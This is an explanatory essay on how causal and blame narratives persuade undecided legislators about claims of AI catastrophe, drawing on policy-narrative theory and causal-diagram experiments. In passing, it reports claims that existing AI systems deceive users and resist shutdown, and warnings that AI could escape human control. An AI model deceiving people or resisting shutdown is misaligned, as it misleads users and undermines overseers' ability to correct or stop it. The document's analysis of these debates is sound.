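# How narratives persuade undecided officials about AI risk and catastrophe claims

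## Policy narratives, undecided officials and AI catastrophe claims

A policy narrative is an account of a public problem with a setting, characters, a plot that links a cause to a harm, and a recommended policy. Campaigners, companies and politicians tell these narratives, and political scientists have studied how they shape public decisions since the 1990s. In 2026, legislators in Washington and London heard many narratives about the AI catastrophe claim, which is that advanced AI could cause mass death, permanent loss of human control or extinction. Some of the legislators had barely thought about this claim before.

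An official can hear the catastrophe claim as expert information, meaning facts, data and technical explanation without characters or plot. In this form, an expert might explain that companies are trying to build superintelligence, AI that surpasses human abilities. The expert might add that some existing systems deceive their users or resist shutdown, although no engineer programmed them to, and that leading specialists do not know how to prevent this. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how García Martínez gave British parliamentarians much of this explanation for ControlAI, a campaign group. An expert might also give a probability. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that he saw a one in four chance of AI's future going "really, really badly", according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing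 AI’s worst harms*, an Associated Press report of December 2026.

On 2 December 2026 Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont, told the Senate a version of the catastrophe story with people in it. He said AI may soon become smarter than human beings, escape their control and threaten their existence. He argued that anyone who calls this alarmist is asking the public to trust the billionaires who own the AI companies to be honest. He also said health departments would shut a restaurant that made its customers sick, yet Congress lets these companies release a product that could wipe out humanity. Common Dreams' *Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* (2026) reported the speech and his bill to ban superintelligence and pause work on other advanced systems until safety rules exist.

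Both versions could be true, and both could be false. But Sanders's listeners also had someone to blame and something to vote for.

### The four elements

The usual tool for taking such accounts apart is the Narrative Policy Framework (NPF), which Michael Jones, Mark McBeth and Elizabeth Shanahan developed with colleagues and named in 2010. Earlier scholars of policy stories had mostly interpreted them one at a time, and many mainstream policy researchers dismissed the work as untestable. Jones, Shanahan and McBeth (2014), in *The Science of Stories*, answer that stories differ in content but share a form, and that researchers can count and compare the parts of that form. Jones, McBeth and Shanahan (2022), in *A Brief Introduction to the Narrative Policy Framework*, give four parts:

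- The setting is the context in which the action happens, including whatever law, geography and evidence the narrator thinks relevant. Sanders described recent disruptions to air travel and banking, and a Congress that had passed no basic safeguards. Audiences tend to accept a setting without much thought, though its facts can be shaky. Common Dreams wrote that Anthropic was halting development of its most advanced models; IBTimes UK's *Bernie Sanders Declares AI a 'National Emergency'* had the company only delaying the training of its next one.
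- The characters are usually victims, villains and heroes, and they can be abstractions such as "the people". Sanders's victims are humanity in general, and his villains are the companies' owners. Congress has an odd double part, as the body that let the danger grow and the only one he asks to end it.
- The plot connects the characters to one another and to the setting over time. It contains the causal story, the part that says what produces the harm and what would prevent it. Crow and Jones (2018), in *Narratives as tools for influencing policy change*, show how much hangs on this. If poverty causes crime, the remedy is to reduce poverty; if bad individual choices cause it, the remedy is to change people's incentives. A causal story that pins the harm on an opposing group is a rival-blaming story.
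- The moral is a policy solution or a call to action. Advocates leave it out more often than one might expect: a 2012 study that Jones and his co-editors cite found that one environmental group, the Buffalo Field Campaign, offered a solution in only 22% of its public documents.

That last omission is a problem when talking to officials. García Martínez recalls a parliamentarian who interrupted her explanation to ask what they could do about it.

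A text can count as a policy narrative without having all four parts. The framework requires only one character and some reference to the policy, so a single sentence about greedy companies and an AI bill would qualify. A finding about "narratives" can therefore concern anything from a full story to a slogan with a villain. Because of this range, some researchers count the elements in a text to measure how much narrative it contains.

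The framework also rests on the stated assumption that narrative is the main way people process information, communicate and reason, with the acknowledgement that researchers rarely test such assumptions. The four elements are useful for describing a story whether or not the assumption is true, but showing that a story persuades an official more than plain facts do would require comparing the two.

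### Frames, arguments and expert information

A frame is the aspect of an issue that a message puts first. In *Discourse, framing and narrative*, van Hulst, Metze and colleagues (2024) give the example of more oil drilling in the Arctic, which a speaker can present as an environmental problem, an economic opportunity for the region or an answer to world energy demand. Someone talking about AI can lead with competition against China or with the safety of children. Neither frame alone supplies a culprit or a sequence of events. In *Narrative and frame analysis*, Aukes, Bontje and Slinger distinguish frames, which are the perspectives people hold, from narratives, which are the expressed products of those perspectives.

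In practice, narrative elements and frames occur together. Wolton, Crow and Heikkila (2022), in *Stepping Forward*, analysed more than 5,000 state and local news articles on hydraulic fracturing and found that the portrayal of characters and solutions varied substantially with the frame. So when a message about AI and China persuades a legislator, the reason may be its villain or its appeal to national competition, and a study that changes both at once cannot separate their effects.

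An argument gives reasons for a conclusion and needs no characters. For example, one could argue that nobody should build a system that nobody can control, that nobody could control a superintelligence, and that therefore nobody should build one. A listener can dispute either premise. Sanders's speech contains something close to this argument, but a listener could also come to favour his bill out of dislike for billionaires, without weighing the premises.

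According to *Narrative and storytelling* (2024), the policy scholar Giandomenico Majone held that evidence exists only in the context of an argument. Expert information, such as survey answers and measurements, is just data until someone uses it in one. One speaker can use Amodei's one-in-four estimate as evidence for a ban, while another can use it as evidence that AI companies exaggerate the power of their products.

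Crow and Jones use the term "knowledge fallacy" for an expert's assumption that people who learn the relevant facts will accept the expert's position. In fact, people filter what they learn through beliefs they already hold. Crow and Jones are equally critical of the hope that a moving human story will win over everyone, because listeners filter stories in the same way.

### What the claim says, and who holds which view

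The AI catastrophe claim combines separate claims about the outcome, its likelihood and its date, and a person can accept some and reject others. Extinction, for example, is a narrower outcome than permanent loss of control. The claim may also be conditional. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that the companies themselves are telling everyone there is a good chance human life ends *if* they succeed in creating superintelligence.

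Some catastrophe claims are about what other people believe. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had quit Anthropic after four months, posted that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reports that several current employees backed him up, and one of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that extinction could come within a few years. Their posts are good evidence of what they believe, but it is harder to tell whether they are right, and an official who hears "the builders themselves say so" can easily confuse the two.

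Three broad positions were on offer in 2026.

Some people think AI catastrophe is likely, or likely enough to demand action now. This camp can include someone who puts the chance at one in four, which is not "likely" in the ordinary sense. It also includes people who accept that they may be wrong. IBTimes UK reports that Sanders allowed that his critics might turn out to be right, but preferred precaution.

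Others think the claim unlikely or unsupported. Pentagon officials dismissed the September warnings as a cyclical panic about data centres, according to The Korea Daily's *AI extinction risk* (2026). One senior House Democrat, speaking anonymously, told Solender that Coxon was wrong and that people who make extreme predictions usually undermine their own credibility. Prior's *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026) reports that some Republican lawmakers instead questioned the motives behind the warnings. A suspect motive is a reason to discount a witness, but it is little evidence of what AI systems will do, and the same is true of Sanders's distrust of the companies' owners.

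People who hold the remaining position put present harms first, though they may still think extinction is possible. According to the Associated Press's summary, the White House used its March 2026 legislative framework to ask Congress to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use the technology. Sanders also listed jobs, privacy and children's well-being, but put them alongside extinction rather than ahead of it.

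### Three kinds of undecided official

An undecided official is a legislator, minister, regulator or staff member who holds none of these positions firmly. How a story can influence such officials probably depends on why they are undecided.

Inattentive officials have not yet considered the question. Senior politicians face far more information than they can use, and for *Surviving Information Overload*, Walgrave and Dejaeghere (2016) interviewed 14 Belgian party leaders and ministers to find out how they choose among it. Officials also ignore what seems to be someone else's job. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, which used surveys from 2022 and 2023, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found that 57% of local officials thought decisions about AI were unlikely to reach them. Solender's anonymous Democrat, though dismissive of Coxon, had a similar attitude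 to AI policy as a whole, and supported a special committee because it would be "a waste" to have staff learn the subject in depth when a committee could do it. A vivid story may briefly catch such an official's attention, but an official who delegates the learning may eventually follow whichever colleague did it.

Uninformed officials are willing to engage but lack the background. Hatz and colleagues found that 52% of local officials felt inadequately informed about AI. The surveys predate the events of 2026 and cover only local government, so the figure for national legislators today could be quite different. García Martínez quotes an advocate who in early 2025 met a member of Congress who did not know that people cannot easily interpret the inner workings of large language models, and a district office director who wanted material explaining what a data centre is. Advocates do have some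 interest in finding legislators who need briefing. An official who has no rival explanation in mind may accept the first coherent causal story as the whole picture, along with its errors.

Other officials know enough but are cross-pressured, pulled in opposite directions. President Trump has bristled at anything that might slow the industry, while 64% of Americans told an AP-NORC poll in September 2026 that AI was developing too fast. Technology companies and investors also plan to spend up to $200 million against politicians they consider unhelpful, according to García Martínez. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, joined a Democrat in introducing a bill to require a "kill switch" in AI systems, and in September wrote that "we need AI to flourish". Another explanation of how AI works would do little for a legislator in this position. A story might help more if it ended in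 a remedy that both the legislator's party and voters could accept.

These are expectations drawn from the three situations, not measured effects, and the same official can be inattentive in March and cross-pressured by October.

Undecided officials are all short of time. A British parliamentarian must keep up with a constituency and current legislation, often with a staff of two to five. When Coxon's warning reached the US House, members had four working days left before the November election. A causal story suits these conditions, whether or not it is true, because it fits a cause, a culprit and a remedy into a few sentences that a staff member can repeat to the boss.

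### From engagement to law

When an official hears one of these stories, the earliest visible result is engagement, meaning observable attention such as opening an email, clicking a link or attending a briefing. Belief may follow, then perhaps a public statement, a vote and finally a law. Researchers have not always separated these stages. Sevenans, Walgrave and Epping point out in *What draws political elites' attention and why* that earlier studies inferred politicians' attention from public acts such as questions and bills, although attention has to come first. The European project described in CORDIS's *Final Report Summary* treated exposure, attention and action as separate things to explain.

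ControlAI's British campaign shows why evidence for one step in persuasion does not establish the next. García Martínez gave 140 introductory briefings between September 2024 and February 2026, and more than 100 parliamentarians backed the group's statement, which mentions extinction in its opening sentence. She treats a public stance as a verifiable sign that the signatory understands the issue and cares about it, but she is inferring that understanding from the signature. Those who agreed to a meeting may already have been inclined to agree with her, and her account does not compare them with parliamentarians who heard something else. Signing also does not commit anyone to the prohibition of superintelligence that ControlAI wants, because the statement asks for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

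Officials can also support action on AI without first accepting the catastrophe claim. Solender's anonymous Democrat rejected Coxon's warning but still supported a select committee on AI. Treating support for the committee as belief in the catastrophe claim would therefore misclassify that member.

Most proposals stall at the later steps. Dozens of members of Congress called for urgent action after Coxon's post, but House Republican leaders gave no sign of treating the issue as pressing, and in December the Associated Press still found no consensus on what a bill should contain. Hatz and colleagues report that 14 of the 191 state AI bills introduced in 2023 became law. Stories could also matter after enactment, since Shanahan, Jones and colleagues (2018) list implementation, regulation and evaluation among the points where scholars think narratives have effects.

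The framework's own researchers are more accepting of indirect measures. In *Narrative power in the narrative policy framework*, Shanahan, DeLeo and colleagues (2025) defend attention and policy decisions as proxies for the outcomes of a narrative's power, but they also recommend a counterfactual, such as an experiment or a comparative study. The counterfactual is especially important because a bill that passes after a stirring speech might have passed without it.

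## How a simple causal story changes a belief

Researchers can find out what a story adds to a decision by inventing a small dataset in which they know what causes what, giving people different stories about it, and recording what those people choose. They can't make this comparison in a congressional debate. But these experiments test only the causal part of a political story and leave out most of what makes it recognisable, including its villains.

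### Stories as causal diagrams

A causal diagram, or directed acyclic graph, is a drawing in which arrows run from causes to effects without forming loops. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026) explain in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* that an arrow from X to Y means that changing X from outside may change Y. The arrow doesn't show how large the effect is or whether it helps or harms. A missing arrow is a firmer claim, because it rules out any direct effect.

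Eliaz and Spiegler (2020), in *A Model of Competing Narratives*, treat a political narrative as a causal diagram that runs from a policy to a result by way of other variables. Their 2018 working paper (Eliaz and Spiegler (2018)) gives an example from US trade:

trade policy → imports from China → manufacturing jobs

Imports tend to be low when protection is high, and jobs tend to be plentiful when imports are low. A voter who reads these correlations as a causal chain from protection to imports to jobs will conclude that protection saves jobs. That conclusion can be wrong even if both correlations are real, for instance if new technology explains why imports and jobs move in opposite directions. A storyteller can therefore mislead without lying about any fact, by choosing which correlations the listener looks at and how to connect them.

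The model needs only a few symbols:

- *a* is the action, which is 1 if the government acts and 0 if it does not.
- *y* is the outcome, with 1 for the good result and 0 for the bad one.
- *z* is the extra variable that the storyteller brings in, such as imports. There can be several.
- P(y=1 | a=1) is the actual share of good results among the cases where a was 1. P with other letters works the same way.
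- B(y=1 | a=1) is what a listener who accepts the story *believes* that share would be.
- *d* is the policy, meaning how often to choose a=1, from never (0) to always (1).
- *d\** is the policy the listener would prefer if the choice made no difference to the outcome, and C is the cost of departing from it.

To get from P to B, the listener takes each variable's actual frequency given its direct causes in the diagram, and multiplies these frequencies together. Statisticians call this the Bayesian-network factorisation formula. For a chain a → z → y it gives:

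B(y=1 | a) = P(z=1 | a) × P(y=1 | z=1) + P(z=0 | a) × P(y=1 | z=0)

Every number on the right comes from accurate data. If the diagram is wrong, the total can be wrong anyway.

Eliaz and Spiegler also need a rule for which story people adopt. They assume that people favour the combination of story and policy that promises the most:

d × B(y=1 | a=1) + (1 − d) × B(y=1 | a=0) − C(d − d\*)

The first two terms give the chance of a good result that the listener expects from the policy, and the last is the policy's cost. The reasoning behind the assumption is that a single voter has almost no influence over policy, and so loses almost nothing by believing something pleasant. That reasoning is weaker for a committee chair, who has more influence over policy.

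Rival stories can therefore survive indefinitely, because each becomes more attractive as the other gains popularity. Ambuehl and colleagues illustrate this with masks during the Covid-19 pandemic. When most people wear masks, cases are low, and the story that masks do nothing becomes attractive because, if it were true, people could stop wearing them and cases would stay low. When few people wear them, cases are high, and people have more hope of lowering them if they believe that masks work. In Eliaz and Spiegler's own example, hawkish and dovish stories about a hostile regime coexist in the same way, and the government acts hawkishly about 59% of the time, even though its policy, by assumption, has no effect on whether the regime falls.

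### One dataset, two opposite recommendations

Charles and Kendall (2025), in *Causal Narratives*, tested the model with an example small enough to work by hand. The action a and the outcome y are independent, and each equals 1 half the time. The extra variable z is 1 only when both of them are. That leaves four combinations, all equally common:

| a | y | z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
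| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Counting rows shows that the outcome y is 1 half the time, whichever action a one picks. In the correct diagram, a → z ← y, no directed path leads from the action to the outcome.

Now suppose someone offers the story "a causes z, and z causes y". The storyteller can point out that z is 1 only when a is 1, and that y is always 1 when z is 1. Both observations are correct. A listener who accepts the chain then reasons as follows:

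- If a=1, z is 1 half the time, and y is then certain to be 1. The other half of the time z is 0, and y is 1 in one of the three rows where z is 0. So B(y=1 | a=1) = 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3.
- If a=0, z is always 0, so B(y=1 | a=0) = 1/3.

The action now seems to double the chance of success. The mistake is in the figure of 1/3, which comes from pooling all the rows where z is 0, because in a chain the action can matter only through z. But in those rows, y is never 1 when a is 1, and is 1 half the time when a is 0. Keeping the two groups separate brings the chance of success back to 1/2 for both actions.

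A different diagram reverses the advice. In Charles and Kendall's "collider" story, a and z each act directly on y, so that two arrows meet there: a → y ← z. This time the storyteller points out that whenever z is 0 and a is 1, y is 0, and recommends a=0 to counteract this. That observation is correct too. The listener now treats z as an outside condition that is 1 a quarter of the time whatever anyone does:

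- If a=1, y is 1 when z is 1 and 0 when z is 0. So B(y=1 | a=1) = 1/4 × 1 + 3/4 × 0 = 1/4.
- If a=0 and z=0, y is 1 half the time. The combination a=0 and z=1 never occurs, so the data supply no figure for it. Call the listener's guess γ, which can be anything from 0 to 1. Then B(y=1 | a=0) = γ/4 + 3/4 × 1/2 = γ/4 + 3/8.

Even if γ is 0, 3/8 is more than 1/4, so a=0 looks better for every possible guess.

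| Belief | Chance of y=1 if a=1 | Chance of y=1 if a=0 | Recommended action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 1/2 | 1/2 | Neither |
| Chain | 2/3 | 1/3 | a=1 |
| Collider | 1/4 | 3/8 to 5/8 | a=0 |

Arguments about guns can have the same two causal structures. An opponent of arming citizens can say that it gives criminals guns, which makes everyone less safe (a chain). A supporter can say that criminals have guns anyway and that armed citizens counteract the threat (a collider). Both sides use the same three variables but disagree about whether arming citizens also arms criminals.

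### What people did with the stories

Charles and Kendall gave their variables neutral names such as "Choice", "Z" and "Y", so that participants would have no prior opinions about them. Each participant studied a table of 16 rows, which the instructions described as a summary of thousands of past observations, and set a policy d on a slider. A good outcome paid a dollar, minus a cost that rose with distance from d=0.5. The participant then saw a story, with a warning that the advice might or might not be useful, and set the policy again. After seeing a competing story or a plain statistical summary, the participant set it a third time.

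Someone who understood that the action had no effect would choose 0.5. Someone who fully believed the chain story would choose 0.75, and someone who fully believed the collider story would choose between 0.22 and 0.41. Among 1,527 Americans who took part online in 2023 and 2024, average policies after the two stories differed by 0.18, each in the direction the formula predicts. Results were similar for 103 students, mostly postgraduates, in a laboratory at the London School of Economics. With full belief, the formula predicts a gap of at least 0.34, so the stories moved people at most about half that far.

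Some of that movement did not depend on the data. Charles and Kendall also showed everyone the chain story next to a table in which z was unrelated to anything, so the data did not contain the pattern the story described. In the online sample 47% of participants shifted towards the story anyway, as did 27% in the laboratory. These figures count anyone who shifted by any amount, so they probably include some people who moved the slider without having changed their minds. The main effects stayed about the same when Charles and Kendall dropped all these participants. Average policies after the chain story were 0.07 higher when the table contained the correlations than when it did not, a modest but clear sign that the correlations matter.

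The chain story influenced choices even when the data contradicted it. About 500 other participants saw tables in which the action did affect the outcome, and choosing a=1 cut the chance of success from 2/3 to 1/3. After hearing the chain story, many of them still chose a=1 more than half the time, which reduced their pay.

Before participants saw any explanation, half of the online sample leaned towards a=1, and only a quarter chose a policy close to 0.5. People who leaned one way hardly moved when the story agreed with them and moved by about 0.21 when it disagreed. Those who began near the middle moved by only 0.08 to 0.10. However, 0.5 was the right answer, and many of this last group may have reached it by counting the rows, so their small shift is weak evidence that undecided officials are hard to persuade.

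To learn how people were reasoning, Charles and Kendall asked another 201 participants to write advice for later ones, paying them each time a reader found it helpful. For the table worked through above, 37% gave sound advice, 14.5% came up with the chain story on their own, and 2% came up with the collider. When the table held no correlations, only 1.5% wrote the chain story. The writers mostly followed their own advice, so they seem to have believed it rather than tried to deceive readers. When 401 new participants read a selection of this advice, the chain stories influenced them about as much as the researchers' versions had influenced earlier participants.

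The most important result for a contested issue is that people who heard two stories chose, on average, policies in between those they chose after either story alone. Adding a correct statistical summary to the chain story likewise moved people only part of the way back to 0.5. In one version of the experiment, participants also stated how likely they thought each of the two causal accounts was. They gave some weight to both in 92% of cases, although 40% of the pairs added up to more than 100%. The pattern also held outside the abstract setting. When 200 Democrats and Republicans judged paired stories about ten real topics, such as taxes and foreign aid, they gave weight to both in 94% of cases. Their answers differed clearly by party only on guns.

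If officials behave the same way, a second story can have an effect without replacing the first. A legislator who hears that AI companies are racing towards disaster, and later that regulation would hand the lead to China, may half-believe both stories and support a mild policy.

### Hope, fit and simplicity

Under Eliaz and Spiegler's account, people should adopt the more hopeful story. In the worked example, the promised net payoff is 0.54 for the chain, 0.50 for the truth and at most 0.49 for the collider, so everyone who heard the chain should have adopted it. Mixed policies are hard to reconcile with this prediction. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a more direct test, in which Ambuehl and Thysen made people choose which of two causal accounts to follow. Most participants guarded against the worst case instead of pursuing the best one. The rule that people adopt the more hopeful story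 has done better outside the laboratory. Angrisani and colleagues found that it could explain how Americans' beliefs about Covid precautions changed over time, but this is weaker support because several other things could produce the same changes.

Schwartzstein and Sunderam propose a different rule in *Using Models to Persuade* (2021). In their model, which Ambuehl and colleagues summarise, a persuader offers an interpretation of data that the listener can also see, and the listener adopts it if it makes the data more probable than their existing view does. For example, if a programme fails five years running and then succeeds five years running, a listener who thinks it has an even chance of success each year would give that exact sequence a probability of 1 in 1,024. If the persuader says that a new director took over in year six and fixed everything, the sequence has a probability of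 1 under that story. The listener therefore adopts the story, and would do so even if the sequence had been luck, because the persuader could see the results before writing it. Fitting a story this closely to past results is overfitting, and a central result of the model is that listeners tend to be persuaded by it.

In an experiment by Barron and Fries, advisers told participants that something had changed partway through a series of ten data points. The claim shifted participants' predictions even when they knew the adviser gained from misleading them. So a legislator who discounts lobbyists may still be swayed by a lobbyist's account of when and why things changed.

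Charles and Kendall (2023), in an earlier version of *Causal Narratives*, note that in both theories people adopt a single story, whereas their participants averaged. A further difficulty for fit as an explanation is that the chain story does not fit their table well. If it were true, about one case in twelve should have a=1, y=1 and z=0, but the table contains no such case. Each link does fit by itself, since a goes with z and z goes with y. Ambuehl and colleagues cite evidence that people judge causal links one at a time and seldom check the whole structure, which would explain why people accept a story made of two sound observations.

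People can check a whole causal story when they have the means. In Ambuehl and Thysen's experiment, participants could look up charts of the relevant correlations, and three fifths consistently rejected the wrong accounts. Tripling the stakes did not help the rest, so they seem to have lacked ability more than effort. A minister with a good analyst is better placed to check such a story than one without.

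Participants invented the chain about seven times as often as the collider, although both have three variables and two arrows. Statistically, a complicated explanation deserves less credit for fitting the results because it could have fit many others, but that cannot explain a preference between two equally simple structures. The chain was easier to construct, since it requires thinking about one cause at a time, while a collider requires thinking about two together. When Charles and Kendall asked people for real-world examples of each, people rated chains as less difficult (4.62 against 4.96 on a scale from 0 to 7). They also produced slightly more chains, though that difference could be chance. When the researchers supplied the stories, however, chain and collider changed people's beliefs by similar amounts. Ease of construction seems to determine which story people already have in mind,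 and to matter much less to how far a new one changes their beliefs.

The simplest message in the experiments told people to choose one action more often than the other, without giving a reason. It worked nearly as well as the full causal chain. Charles and Kendall think the instruction prompted people to find the chain themselves, and its effect was indeed 0.05 larger when the table contained the correlations. Ambuehl and colleagues treat the result as a caveat to the whole experiment, since every story also ended in an instruction. Their objection is fair, because part of an explanation's apparent effect may come from being told what to do, and these experiments cannot cleanly separate the two.

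### AI catastrophe, where the outcome has no record

In all of these datasets the outcome sometimes happened and sometimes did not. AI has never caused a human extinction, so no such variation exists for the AI catastrophe claim. Let a=1 mean that governments allow companies to build superintelligence, z=1 that someone has built it, and y=1 that humanity survives. A listener who accepts the chain from permission to superintelligence to survival or extinction would calculate:

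B(y=1 | a=1) = P(z=1 | a=1) × P(y=1 | z=1) + P(z=0 | a=1) × P(y=1 | z=0)

We can take the last factor from history, where it is 1 so far, but not P(y=1 | z=1), the chance of surviving superintelligence, because that case has not occurred. The collider story had the same kind of gap in γ, but the advice there was the same whatever value the listener guessed, while here it depends almost entirely on the guess. Amodei's one-in-four estimate is roughly a guess at a number of this kind, although he did not confine it to extinction. An official who reasons that AI will not wipe anyone out because it never has is also guessing, and has set the number at 1.

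Storytellers on every side therefore take correlations from other sources, such as incidents. The deception and resistance to shutdown that García Martínez described in her briefings can serve as the middle of a chain from capability, through loss of control, to catastrophe. Medical researchers reason similarly when they cannot wait decades to see whether salt shortens lives. They measure whether salt raises blood pressure and rely on the link between blood pressure and lifespan. But Ambuehl and colleagues report that someone who fits a chain through one such intermediate measure can infer a correlation as high as 0.5 between two unrelated things. If that person can freely choose many intermediate links, the false correlation can come arbitrarily close to 1.

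A long causal chain can have some evidence for every link even when its two ends are unrelated. This applies both to the path from today's deceptive chatbot to extinction and to the path from a safety rule to slower American companies, then Chinese dominance, then the loss of American security. Either chain may still be true, but evidence for the separate links is not enough to show it. An official should also ask what anyone has observed about the two ends together.

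A steady rise in what AI systems can do is evidence about when z might become 1, but it is hardly evidence about what happens afterwards. The same trend appears in stories about AI curing diseases. People who expect catastrophe usually add that superintelligence would be a break with the past, so earlier technologies are a poor guide. People who dismiss the claim see no break, as when Pentagon officials called the September warnings a cyclical panic. Under Schwartzstein and Sunderam's rule, the two accounts are nearly tied because both fit a past without AI extinctions, so an official who prefers one must do so for some reason other than its fit to the outcome data.

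Analogies may be the most powerful source. Ambuehl and colleagues describe experiments by Kemp and co-authors in which people who had learned how earlier objects were grouped judged a new object from very little evidence, by deciding which group it belonged to. Sanders's restaurant comparison encourages listeners to do the same. If they accept that an AI company is like a restaurant that poisons its customers, they can apply everything they know about hygiene inspections to AI, including the belief that inspections work. The Pentagon's comparison groups AI with past scares that came to nothing. In both cases, the conclusion depends mostly on the choice of group, which listeners rarely hear defended.

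The model does explain well how people in the AI debate can agree on the facts and still want opposite policies. Someone who thinks American restraint would lead China to slow down too has a chain, in which restraint affects safety through Chinese AI development, and favours restraint. Someone who thinks China will press on regardless has a collider, in which restraint and Chinese development affect safety separately, and favours speed. More data on how fast Chinese laboratories are advancing would not settle this, because the two disagree about whether American policy affects that speed.

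The model also helps explain reactions to insiders' warnings. A warning from an AI company may reflect real danger or a wish to make the product sound powerful. Ambuehl and colleagues show how evidence with two possible causes can move people's beliefs further apart. An official who already thinks the danger is real has little need for the second explanation, but one who thinks the danger is far-fetched will become more suspicious of the company after the same warning, as some Republican lawmakers did.

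Hope is a weaker explanation. ControlAI found plenty of parliamentarians willing to sign a statement that mentions extinction, but if people adopted whichever story promised most, they would always prefer the story that there is no danger, which offers survival without a ban. Guarding against the worst case explains the signatures better, and resembles Sanders's own case for precaution. But this principle no longer points to a clear choice when the other side also warns of a catastrophe. An official who fears both extinction and defeat by a foreign power cannot avoid both by choosing the cautious option, because the two sides disagree about which option is cautious.

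The basic model also has no characters. The worked example would be the same if Sanders's speech didn't mention billionaires. A later extension by Eliaz and co-authors deals with blame for particular groups.

The experimental results may not carry over to officials. Charles and Kendall's participants could see every relevant correlation, and none had to vote on anything. Charles and Kendall leave open what happens when people know the correlations only partly or not at all, which is the situation of an official hearing about AI catastrophe. They suggest that people in that situation may be less inclined to build their own explanation, and that a full story might then have a larger advantage over a bare recommendation than it did in the experiments.

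## Stories that blame a rival group

Charles and Kendall's experimental stories were about variables named "Z" and "Y", so nobody in them was at fault. Most political stories have a culprit, which gives listeners a group to regulate, sue or vote out.

### How a misfortune becomes a political problem

In "Causal Stories and the Formation of Policy Agendas" (Political Science Quarterly, 1989), the political scientist Deborah Stone argued that a hardship stays outside politics as long as people attribute it to nature or fate. It becomes a political problem when they blame it on human action, because then someone could have acted differently and a government could make them do so. For example, voters don't blame anyone for a lack of rain, but they may well blame someone for a leaking reservoir.

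Stone sorted causes by asking whether anyone directed the action and whether anyone intended its result. The answers give four types:

| | No one intended the result | Someone intended the result |
|---|---|---|
| No one directed the action | Accidental: a hurricane floods a town | Mechanical: an official applies a rule to the letter, as its designers wanted |
| Someone directed the action | Inadvertent: a school reform crowds out art and music | Intentional: a company sells a product that it knows to be harmful |

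*Developing Causal Stories*, part of an open textbook on public administration, gives real examples of inadvertent and intentional causes. The No Child Left Behind Act of 2001 was an inadvertent cause because Congress wanted to close gaps in achievement between American pupils, but schools responded by teaching to the test and neglecting art, history and music. Cigarette manufacturers were an intentional cause because they kept selling tobacco after receiving evidence that it was harmful.

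Mechanical causes are harder to picture. They are things with no will of their own that people have designed, programmed or trained to produce certain results. The textbook's example is the false missile alert that Hawaii sent its residents in 2018. Human error triggered the alert, and officials blamed a flaw in the alert system for the slow correction. The case fits the category only loosely, because nobody designed the system to be slow, but it shows why an official facing criticism might prefer a mechanical explanation.

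Advocates usually gain by moving a problem towards the intentional type. In Stone's account, the government can stop a deliberate culprit, punish them or charge them for the damage. The accusation also unites the people harmed and lends authority to whoever offers the remedy. It changes the remedy too, because people who did harm by mistake may stop once someone tells them, so information or a small amendment could be enough, whereas those who did it knowingly already have the information, which makes compulsion look necessary.

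However, calling a harm "intentional" can mean either that a company wanted it or that the company knew about it. The textbook counts the tobacco companies as an intentional cause because they knew about the harm, although they wanted profits and presumably would have preferred their customers to stay healthy. An advocate with evidence that a company knew can easily leave an audience believing that the company wanted people to suffer.

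Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler (2025), in *False Narratives and Political Mobilization*, quote Stone's observation that when one side tries to "push a problem into the realm of human purpose", the other side pushes it back towards nature or accuses someone else. When American prices rose in 2022, Republicans blamed President Biden and the Democratic Congress. Democrats responded in both ways, saying that Covid-19 had disrupted supply chains and that large corporations were overcharging.

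### Taking credit for keeping a group out

Eliaz, Galperti and Spiegler extended Eliaz and Spiegler's earlier model of causal diagrams by adding several social groups, which form coalitions and compete for support. They assume that only policy affects the outcome, and they allow three kinds of narrative about it. A true narrative attributes the outcome to the policy. A "denial" narrative attributes it to outside forces, such as a world recession. A "tribal" narrative attributes it to which groups hold power and leaves policy out. Their example is the slogan "national security is strong when the Left is out of power".

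Such a slogan can mislead even when the record it cites is accurate, as a simple calculation shows. Suppose ten past periods represent a country's long-run experience. Group R governed in six of them and never adopted the one policy that works. Other groups governed in the other four and adopted it in two. The policy produces a good outcome 80% of the time, and good outcomes never happen without it.

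| Who governed | Periods | Periods with the policy | Rate of good outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | 6 | 0 | 0% |
| Other groups | 4 | 2 | 40% |
| Everyone together | 10 | 2 | 16% |

The 40% comes from multiplying how often governments without R adopted the policy by how often the policy works:

P(good outcome | R out of power) = 2/4 × 0.8 = 0.4

A new coalition can say that things go well 40% of the time when R is out of power, and promise to keep R out. All of that 40% comes from the two periods in which somebody adopted the policy, so the coalition is taking credit for other people's work. If it adopts nothing itself, its true chance of success is zero.

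A political group has a motive to blame a rival if the effective policy is unpopular. Eliaz and colleagues give the example of a coalition that usually refuses to tax wealth, so inequality tends to rise while it governs. Its rivals can promise to reduce inequality by keeping that coalition out of office, and then refuse to tax wealth as well. Their supporters escape the tax and still feel that someone is doing something about inequality.

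The slogan about R is partly true. R's governments failed every time, so removing R was necessary unless it changed its policy, but it is a mistake to treat removal as sufficient.

A coalition that leaves R out also loses R's supporters. In the model, a coalition's total support is the chance of success it promises multiplied by its groups' readiness to rally behind its policy. A coalition that includes R and blames outside forces can promise only the overall average, 16%, while one that excludes R can promise 40%, two and a half times as much. Excluding R therefore increases total support as long as the remaining groups' readiness to rally is more than 40% of the wider coalition's. A coalition that adopts the effective policy and explains it honestly can promise 80%, but it still loses to the coalition that excludes R and does nothing if people are less than half as ready to rally for the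 policy as for inaction.

The story becomes less persuasive the longer it is used. If governments without R go another four periods without adopting the policy, the record becomes two adoptions in eight periods, and the promise falls to 20%. In a two-party version, Eliaz and colleagues find that this decay can produce a cycle. A party that raises taxes governs for a while, and public services improve. Its opponent then wins on a platform of low taxes, saying that services depend on outside forces. As services get worse, the original party returns to power because of its reputation, but it keeps taxes low too. When that reputation fades, people again support higher taxes to improve services.

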